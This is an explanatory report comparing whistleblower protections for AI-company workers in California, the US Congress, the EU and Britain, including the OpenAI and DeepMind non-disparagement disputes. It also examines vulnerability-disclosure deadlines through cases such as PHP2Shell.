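The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people give trade secrets to government officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The whistleblower bill has no matching immunity for reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, so an employee who reported such a danger could get their job back and still have to defend a trade secrets lawsuit over the documents they handed over.

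A company could reasonably object that the bill is too broad. Engineers and managers often disagree in good faith about how to respond to a risk, and the bill would let any of them take the disagreement, with confidential details, to a member of Congress. However, the bill only stops the employer from punishing the person who reports. Officials could still side with the company, and the requirement of reasonable belief excludes reports with no real basis. Outsiders have difficulty proving what an AI company knew about a risk, so the earlier warnings seem to justify the bill's breadth.

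### What happens to the bill when this Congress ends

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Congress has not passed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. This was a promising route because Congress passes a defense bill every year.

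The Senate then failed, by a vote of 50 to 46, to bring its defense bill to the floor, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). The House had passed its own version by 216 to 212. POGO explained that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the text its Armed Services Committee had written. In that case, the whistleblower amendment would reach the final bill only if the negotiators added it. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that they were still working on the bill in late November.

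In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip the normal debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start over in committee. The protections could still become law as part of the defense bill if Congress passes that bill in time.

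### New York and the other pending bills

New York asked for tips in September 2026 and has a portal to receive them, but the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models, contains no whistleblower protections of its own. Workers have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which is broader than California's general whistleblower law. Section 740 covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it protects reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

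Under Section 740, a worker who goes straight to the portal could also lose protection. Before going to a public body, an employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. There are exceptions, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when the employee reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence.

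A federal law on frontier AI (the most capable models) is less certain to protect workers. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. They later split the draft into several bills and put the safety rules for the most capable models in the FRONTIER Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that bill would require companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. These duties would help workers indirectly, because California already protects employees who report breaches of federal law, and S. 1792 would do the same across the country.

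A federal law could also take protection away. Trahan's office told Saxena that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have moved the safety rules in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. If Congress replaced SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework without creating an equivalent one, California employees who reported a company for breaking its framework would no longer be reporting a violation of state law. Transformer reported in December that neither the revised bill nor two other major proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. None of the three looks likely to pass soon. Separate Senate talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

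### How the European Union protects reports

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act applies the directive to these reports, and the protection took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported a breach only if the conduct also broke a law the directive already covered, such as the rules on product safety or privacy.

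The directive protects many more people than SB 53, including employees, the self-employed, contractors' staff, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former workers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which would be useful in places where couples often work in the same industry. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. They can report inside the company or go directly to the authorities, but the rules for going to the press are stricter.

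Under the EU directive, a breach must still involve the law, but the definition is broad. It includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it, and employees may report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. The AI Act also makes more conduct unlawful. Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of serious large-scale harm. A warning about behavior that might be legal in most US states can therefore concern a violation of the law in the EU.

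The directive's rule on evidence is especially favorable to workers. If a worker reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, such as dismissal, demotion or a negative performance review, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds. In California or under the federal bill, the worker would first have to show that the report contributed to the harm, which can be difficult when the employer has all the relevant emails.

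Workers who reveal confidential information also have a defense if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. The defense covers trade secrets but not crimes committed to obtain the information, such as hacking. As in the federal bill, employers cannot use contracts or arbitration agreements to remove these rights. Compensation and penalties vary because each EU country puts the directive into its own law.

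The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. People can use the tool to send encrypted reports, receive updates and answer questions without revealing who they are. Anonymity may prevent retaliation, and if the employer identifies the person anyway, the directive still applies. Neither fully protects somebody on a five-person team, because the employer may guess who sent the report and find another excuse to dismiss them.

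### A product engineer who finds a broken promise

Suppose a product engineer in San Francisco works for a large AI developer but has no responsibility for safety. In its published framework, the company promises an outside test for biological-weapons risks before every major release. While preparing a launch, the engineer discovers that the company has canceled the test to save time. Yet the company claims in its new transparency report that it followed the framework.

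In California, the engineer is probably not a covered employee and so has no right to report a catastrophic danger on that ground alone. But SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework and forbids materially false statements about doing so, so the engineer can report two suspected violations. Section 1102.5 protects a report of either one to the Attorney General, another government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. How the engineer describes the problem could matter a great deal, because a message that warns only that the model might help somebody make a pathogen, without mentioning the canceled test, does not describe a violation. An independent contractor would not have clear protection in either case.

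No federal law written for AI workers protects the engineer today. S. 1792, the federal bill, is broader than SB 53 in most ways but might not help the engineer much, because breaking a company's own framework is not in itself a breach of federal law. The engineer would have to argue that canceling the test was a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. That argument would be strong if earlier results had shown the model giving useful advice on pathogens, but weak if the test was a routine precaution. The false transparency report could be another basis for protection, since deceiving consumers or investors can break federal law. The bill would give a contractor the same rights as the engineer.

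**The European Union.** The engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries and would probably not prevent a dismissal under a Californian contract. An engineer doing the same job in Paris would be much better protected. Canceling an important test could breach the company's legal duty to assess systemic risks, even though the AI Act does not make every promise in a company's framework binding and the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies write such frameworks, is voluntary. The Paris engineer would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached this duty, and the company would have to justify any dismissal that followed.

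| | California | Federal bill (S. 1792) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not law; expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees, with extra rights for those who manage critical risks | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff, some relatives and colleagues |
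| What they can report | Legal violations; covered employees can also report catastrophic dangers | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, lapses that expose advanced AI to theft | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act |
| Who can receive an outside report | Any government agency for violations; the Attorney General or a federal authority for catastrophic dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | National authorities, the AI Office |
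| What the worker must show | The report contributed to the punishment | The report contributed to the punishment | The worker made a report and then suffered harm |
| The engineer's report of a broken framework | Protected, if there is reasonable cause to believe it | Protected only if it also shows an unaddressed danger or a breach of federal law | Probably protected for someone who works in the EU |

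## The case for letting insiders warn the public

If the engineer in San Francisco reports the canceled test to the Attorney General, the Attorney General may decide not to act, and the people who use the model would not know that anyone had raised a concern. Some current and former employees of AI companies therefore want the freedom to warn the public directly, at least when confidential reports have failed.

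### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this case in an open letter on 4 June 2024. According to TIME, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

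In Right to Warn, as the letter became known, the signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits a worker has already earned.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
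3. It will support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualify the fourth principle by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they say, employees should stay free to go to the public.

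They said that the process must reach all three recipients. Even OpenAI's detailed policy falls short of this, because it describes routes to the company and the authorities but none to an independent expert organization. They did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, and a company will usually consider its own adequate.

The letter also explains why its signatories did not want to rely on regulators alone. Companies know much more than outsiders about their models' abilities and weaknesses, and in 2024 they had only weak duties to share that knowledge with governments. Many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated, so a regulator could receive an accurate warning and have no rule to enforce. A public warning can reach legislators, who could write the missing rule, and customers, who could stop using the product.

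This argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because California and the EU have since required large developers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. It still applies to dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The first principle describes a practice at OpenAI. On 17 May 2024, Vox published details of the company's exit agreement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign it, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

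The ban on criticism was more effective because it was secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes a term that required the employee to keep the agreement's contents confidential "now and forever". Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Quartz reports that Kokotajlo, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, gave up his equity so he could criticize the company openly.

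Altman apologized the day after the Vox report. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat to equity, though his signature does not prove that he read every clause. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reports. Markov was not a neutral witness, because he gave the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI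 and by then worked for its competitor Anthropic.

OpenAI changed its position within a week of the first report. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company promised to remove the clause from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from it. It did not release those whose clause was "mutual", meaning OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them.

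If OpenAI never canceled any equity, the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet. A company can therefore truthfully say it has never enforced such a clause, even when the clause has stopped people from speaking.

Other companies also used non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to disclose it. But Anthropic said it would still honor its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

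### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

OpenAI's apology did not settle whether its agreements had been legal. Whistleblowers submitted complaints to the SEC in June 2024, and on 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the agency's chair to ask for an investigation. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

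- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even if the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

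Kohn asked the SEC to fine companies that had used such terms, even if they had since removed them, and to make the companies tell current and former staff that the terms were void. Senator Grassley followed up on 1 August with a letter asking Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, and how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). The second question was a good test of the alleged consent rule, because an employee who asks for permission reveals the plan to report.

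The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reports that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have done little for people who wanted to speak publicly, because the alleged violations concern contact with the authorities and the rewards for it. OpenAI could have corrected all four and still forbidden its former staff to talk to a journalist.

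### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

More than two years later, a similar clause at Google DeepMind in London became public. On 21 October 2026 the BBC interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said she was in principle not allowed to criticize Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch wrote that it forbade all criticism forever and made no exception for legally protected disclosures.

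Liguori's interview led current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. One of two employees who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post said of public statements by staff that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms", according to NDTV.

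Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, removing the restriction on criticism after they leave. New hires still may not disparage the company while they work there. Google did not change existing contracts or say whether it would.

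Current employees want Google to amend those contracts too. As Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out, an employer's assurance that it will not use a clause is not the same as deleting it. A future executive could withdraw the assurance, and a researcher considering speaking out in 2030 would have to guess whether it still held. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

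Google says staff can safely raise concerns internally (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). But Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed. Google promised not to enforce the clause nine days after he and Liguori went public. OpenAI had reversed its policy six days after Vox's report.

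These two cases are good evidence that publicity can make a company act quickly. They are weaker evidence that it would make a company fix a dangerous model, because delaying a launch can cost far more than deleting a contract clause. Google may also have changed its terms for new hires before the publicity, since its spokesperson said only that the change was recent.

### When EU law protects a public warning

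The US laws that protect reports to the authorities do not explicitly protect people who go to the press. The EU's Whistleblower Directive does, under conditions set out in Article 15, *Public Disclosures*. Ordinarily, a whistleblower first reports to the authorities, with or without also reporting inside the company. If nobody takes appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback, the whistleblower may go public and keep the directive's protection.

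That time is normally three months, though external authorities can take up to six, according to a European Parliament summary. A person who gives the company three months before approaching an authority could therefore wait six to nine months. Reporting to both at once avoids the extra three months. A report made only to the company does not meet the ordinary condition, however long the company ignores it.

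A person can skip the wait if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Article 15 gives emergencies and the risk of irreversible damage as examples. They can also skip it if reporting to the authorities would carry a risk of retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

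Article 15 requires a person either to have reported first or to believe there is an imminent danger. The Parliament's summary makes the rule sound stricter than it is by stating that both are required.

### The British tests and section 43J

To be protected under Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger does not have to be illegal or occur in Britain, which makes the British list broader than the EU's for AI risks. But the worker loses protection if making the disclosure is itself a crime, which seriously restricts anyone who knows about classified military work.

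The tests become stricter when the worker goes beyond the employer or an official body that the government has designated for the subject. For a wider disclosure, such as one to a newspaper, section 43G requires the worker to believe reasonably that the information is substantially true and not to be acting for personal gain. One of three further conditions must also hold:

- The worker reasonably expects punishment for reporting to the employer or the designated body.
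- No designated body exists for the problem, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer is likely to conceal or destroy the evidence.
- The worker has already reported substantially the same information to the employer or the designated body.

Finally, going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal would consider who received the information, how serious the failure was and whether it was continuing, whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence the employer owed to someone else, and what the employer or official body had done about any earlier report. Under section 43H, the three further conditions do not apply if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature", but the other tests still do.

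Suppose engineers in Paris and London each discover that their employer has canceled a promised test for biological-weapons risks. The table shows when each could probably tell a newspaper and keep legal protection.

| Situation | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer has told only the company | No, unless an exception applies | Possibly, if going public is reasonable |
| An official body has had the report for three months and done nothing | Yes | Probably; the Act sets no fixed wait |
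| The launch is tomorrow, and earlier tests showed that the model helps with pathogens | Yes, as an imminent danger | Probably, as an exceptionally serious failure |
| The cancellation endangers people but breaks no law | No | Possibly, on health or safety grounds |

Section 43J of the British act voids any agreement between a worker and an employer insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google could not use its lifetime clause to stop a DeepMind researcher from making one. The section does not affect the rest of the clause. A researcher who says in an interview that Google should not sell AI to armies may be giving an opinion about a lawful business decision, which is probably not a protected disclosure. Researchers also have to predict how a tribunal would apply tests as vague as "reasonable in all the circumstances", and the cautious choice is to say nothing. The promise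 not to enforce the clause, and the refusal so far to delete it, therefore matter even though the law already limits the clause.

### How the three-month wait compares with a software deadline

The EU's three-month deadline is about as long as the 90 days that Project Zero has traditionally given software vendors. Both deadlines discourage the recipient from delaying.

But someone who finds a flaw in a program has a copy of the program and can demonstrate the flaw as easily on day 90 as on day one. An employee's proof is in meeting notes and test results that the employer controls and may be able to put out of the employee's reach. Waiting can therefore make a true warning harder to prove. The directive's exception for concealed evidence addresses this only if the employee sees the risk in time.

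It is also much harder to tell when an employer has fixed the problem. Someone who finds a software flaw can run the attack again after the patch. But if an employee says that a model needs more testing, the company may reply that it has reviewed the matter and is satisfied. A court would have to decide whether that was "appropriate action", perhaps years after the employee spoke, and the employee bears the risk of having misjudged the response. Project Zero avoids this kind of argument by setting a fixed date.

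Three months can also be too long to wait when a product is about to launch. Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team rushed its tests of the model GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date. An employee who reported this during the tests and then waited three months would have gone public after the launch. The exception for imminent danger might have applied, but hurried testing does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

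### What a public warning can damage

The most serious objection to public warnings is that attackers can read them too. An employee who wants to prove that a model gives dangerous advice might publish the prompt that produces it, and one worried that a model could be stolen might reveal where the security is weak.

Spider's Web argues that criticizing an employer does not make a worker impartial, and that the worker may misjudge a risk, lack context, or simply disagree with a lawful decision. For example, a researcher who doesn't know about another team's filter for pathogen requests could alarm the public about a problem the company has already dealt with. Spider's Web concludes that companies should not silence their staff, but that staff should not leak every internal dispute.

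Public warnings can also break confidences. If engineers expect their messages to appear in a newspaper, they may stop writing down their doubts, which would weaken the internal discussions that resolve most safety concerns.

These are good reasons to protect confidential information, but they do not justify a lifetime ban on criticism. A confidentiality agreement already covers prompts, security details and private messages. A non-disparagement clause also bans criticism that reveals none of these, even criticism based entirely on public information.

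### What a careful warning can leave out

Insiders can often warn the public without revealing details that would do harm. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner argues that Google abandoned its ethical commitments when it signed a military contract. He does not quote anyone's private words without permission, describes private conversations as briefly as possible, and otherwise relies on public information and his own actions. Readers still learn that he warned senior managers, who had insisted Google would not sign, and that in his view they largely ignored him.

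The engineer who knows about the canceled test could be just as careful. Without mentioning a pathogen, a prompt or a colleague, the engineer could say that the company promised an outside test before every major release, canceled it for this one, and then claimed to have followed its framework. Outsiders could compare this account with the published promise and ask the company for the test results. But the cancellation is probably confidential, so even this warning might break the engineer's contract. The fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter therefore has to cover some confidential information.

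Withholding details from a public warning works less well when the danger is something the model can do, because without the prompt or the test results, the public has to trust the employee's judgment. The employee can give the full evidence to a regulator and publish only a summary, which at least lets journalists ask the regulator what it has found.

Omitting details also does nothing to prevent honest mistakes. Trying a confidential route first should catch many of them. The company can answer the remaining false alarms with its own evidence, although it may have to choose between protecting its reputation and keeping its secrets. An occasional false alarm seems acceptable when the concern is a skipped test for biological weapons, but it is harder to justify in an ordinary disagreement about whether a product is ready. The British tests take account of how serious the failure is, and they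 separate these cases in roughly the right way.

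## Whether secrecy still protects users while a flaw is being fixed

Publishing an unrepaired software flaw usually helps attackers, whereas an insider can often warn the public about a company without doing so. The case for a short disclosure deadline therefore depends on how well secrecy still protects users. Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines because they think secrecy protects users much less than it used to. Whether they are right depends on how often other people find a flaw during the embargo, how quickly attackers can use a patch, and whether a deadline speeds up the repair.

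### How often other people find the same flaw

Researchers tried to measure rediscovery well before AI models could search code. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied data on more than 200 secret flaws from a private group that built attacks with them. They estimated that other people made about 5.7% of a stockpile public within a year, and that a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

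For *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and Android. They estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year. For Android, the figure was about 20% after 90 days and rose only slightly over the following month.

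The RAND method misses anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, so it probably understates rediscovery. Herr and his coauthors studied software that many people search for bugs, often for a reward, so their rediscovery rate may be too high for obscure products. Neither team could measure how often criminals or spies find a flaw during an embargo, which is what matters most to users.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw that let customers of an online store pay nothing. When Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported it in April 2026, the store told him that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Anand asks how many others found the flaw and stayed silent. His worry is reasonable, but one store can't show how often several people find the same flaw, especially since anyone with a browser could test this store.

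Anthropic, which has seen many more cases, said in its November announcement, quoted by ITPro, that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but it gave no figure. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 rate to compare with those from 2017. Anthropic could help by publishing the share of its reports that were duplicates.

The rate probably also varies widely between flaws. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, told a security mailing list that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with an AI model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the cost of discovery matters. A flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is unlikely to stay secret for long, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find might.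 The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost up to $20,000, which would have discouraged a casual attacker but not a government.

### How quickly attackers can use a patch

Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, but building a working attack from there used to take an expert days or weeks. For comparison, Ablon and Bogart found that the private group they studied needed a median of 22 days to build an attack after finding a flaw on its own.

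Anand tried the same task on recent patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and had a working attack in 30 minutes with help from a language model. This too is a single case, and he could only crash a test program on his own machine, which is much easier than taking control of somebody else's server.

Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that tools for attacking WordPress, a program for managing websites, appeared online within hours of a disclosure on 17 July, and that people immediately began scanning for sites to attack.

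Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time after a patch to exploit the flaw. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* quotes the team calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The assumption is sensible for planning, since a vendor who prepares for the worst will deliver updates faster, but rather few published cases support it as a description of what usually happens.

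The Linux flaws known as Dirty Frag show what can happen when details come out before users can get a patch. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with the organizations that distribute Linux, to give them time to prepare updates. Within hours, a third party published details of the attack. The Decoder describes this as an independent discovery, but the third party may have learned of the flaws from patches Kim had already submitted in public. Kim then consulted the distributors and published everything. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were using the flaws.

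Dirty Frag is good evidence that even a very short embargo can fail. It is weaker evidence of how fast attackers can develop an exploit from a patch, because in this case they had a complete public demonstration to copy.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws that OpenAI helped to repair in October 2026, is a more informative case because several companies recorded what attackers did before and after the fix. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* notes that about 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP.

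A developer had found the first signs of the problem in 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. PHP's security team worked on several solutions, but feared releasing a wrong one and had many other duties, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, blamed a structural failure in its decision-making and resources, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

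On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that an attacker could use the problem to take control of a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and on 24 August Wiz reported another way to exploit it. Three organizations had therefore found the problem within two weeks, but only Wiz's discovery was clearly independent. Calif was using OpenAI's tools as part of an OpenAI program, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

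The repair became PHP's top priority but still took more than two months, which OpenAI attributes to the major changes it required. PHP planned to release it on 22 October. The embargo held until the last few days, as the timeline shows. Most of the timeline comes from *PHP2Shell*, in which the internet company Fastly combines the PHP Foundation's account with its own records. The information about attempts against Amazon's decoys comes from Infosecurity Magazine.

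| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers circulate online, with a wrong release time but no technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP confirms that a release is coming and moves it forward a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working, then deletes it, but copies spread |
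| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes the fix early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

The first leak seems to have been an honest mistake. A self-employed consultant posted the identifiers on the forum Hacker News to alert other PHP users, and later apologized. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a contact had told the consultant there was no embargo, after hearing the same from somebody else.

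Chainguard broke the embargo deliberately. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance so that its users could update as soon as PHP released the fix. The PHP Foundation complained that by publishing more than six hours early, Chainguard let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had first talked to several other researchers and had given the fix to everyone, not just customers. The video had already partly broken the secrecy, which makes his decision somewhat easier to defend.

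Many organizations took sites or services offline as a precaution. London's Metropolitan Police, several Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site that carried its security guidance.

### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the fix came out, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after, and eventually millions. These counts overstate the danger, because about a third of the early scanning Fastly recorded was labelled defensive by its senders, and a security expert told ITPro that many of the attack programs in circulation had been generated with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work.

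Attacks did succeed, but more slowly than Anand's 30 minutes would suggest. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes the first confirmed success, against a researcher's decoy servers. This success had become public by 26 October, five days after the patch. Earlier attacks may have succeeded unnoticed. From 30 October, attackers also used the flaws against Check Point security equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

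The most serious known break-in was at a network affiliated with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* reports that an attacker, whom Palo Alto Networks describes as Chinese-speaking, got in through that company's firewalls and tried to steal the passwords of everyone on the network. Three weeks after the patch, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. An attack that works in a laboratory has to be adapted to each server, which is hard to do remotely. But attackers could also have read passwords from a server without taking it over, which may have left no trace.

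Most users who had to install the fix themselves did not do so in the time they had. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that had not shown a repaired version the day after the release. Where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, about 96% of sites showed the fix within two days. On cloud servers, where each owner has to install updates, 13% showed it after two days and 23% after two weeks. These are minimum figures, because some systems install a fix without changing the version number visible to outsiders. Even so, hiding the technical details for another month would have protected many of these owners only if they had updated during that month. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix on 19 November, according to Cybernews' *PHP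 won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

Both sides of the deadline dispute can cite PHP2Shell. The flaws stayed secret for nearly ten weeks while dozens of engineers and companies worked on the fix, with no known attack until the last few days. But the attempted attack on 17 October came before any known leak, and Amazon could not explain how the attacker had learned of the flaws. There may have been a leak or another rediscovery.

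### Whether a deadline makes the repair come sooner

Even if attackers often find a flaw during an embargo, publishing it early helps users only if it gets them a fix or some other protection sooner. The best-known older evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. It uses records from CERT/CC and another database to compare how fast vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than companies selling closed software.

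The study is good evidence that publicity can speed up repairs. But it measures what vendors do once a flaw is public and their users are already in danger, whereas a deadline is meant to get the flaw fixed before then. The vendors in the study also had far fewer reports to handle than vendors do now. Pressure can speed up a company that is slow because it has other priorities, but it does less for a team already working as fast as it can.

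Project Zero's record is more relevant. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws it reported before the deadline or within the grace period, but nobody knows what they would have done without a deadline. The team's "Full 90" rule of 2020 rewarded early fixes, but Project Zero saw no significant shift in how quickly vendors developed patches, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*. However, the incentive was weak and the deadline had not changed, so the result does not show how vendors would respond to a shorter one.

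Silvanovich pointed out that volunteer projects already fixed nearly all the flaws Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, although they had 90. A 30-day deadline can hardly speed up those repairs. It will affect the slower commercial vendors, which have more time to save but are also more likely to miss the deadline.

PHP's experience suggests that a deadline may matter less than a convincing demonstration. For two years the team had no firm date and made little progress. It then finished in 71 days, after Calif had shown how serious the problem was and the PHP Foundation had set up a larger security team. A deadline in 2024 might have made the team act sooner, but it might also have led to the faulty fix the team feared.

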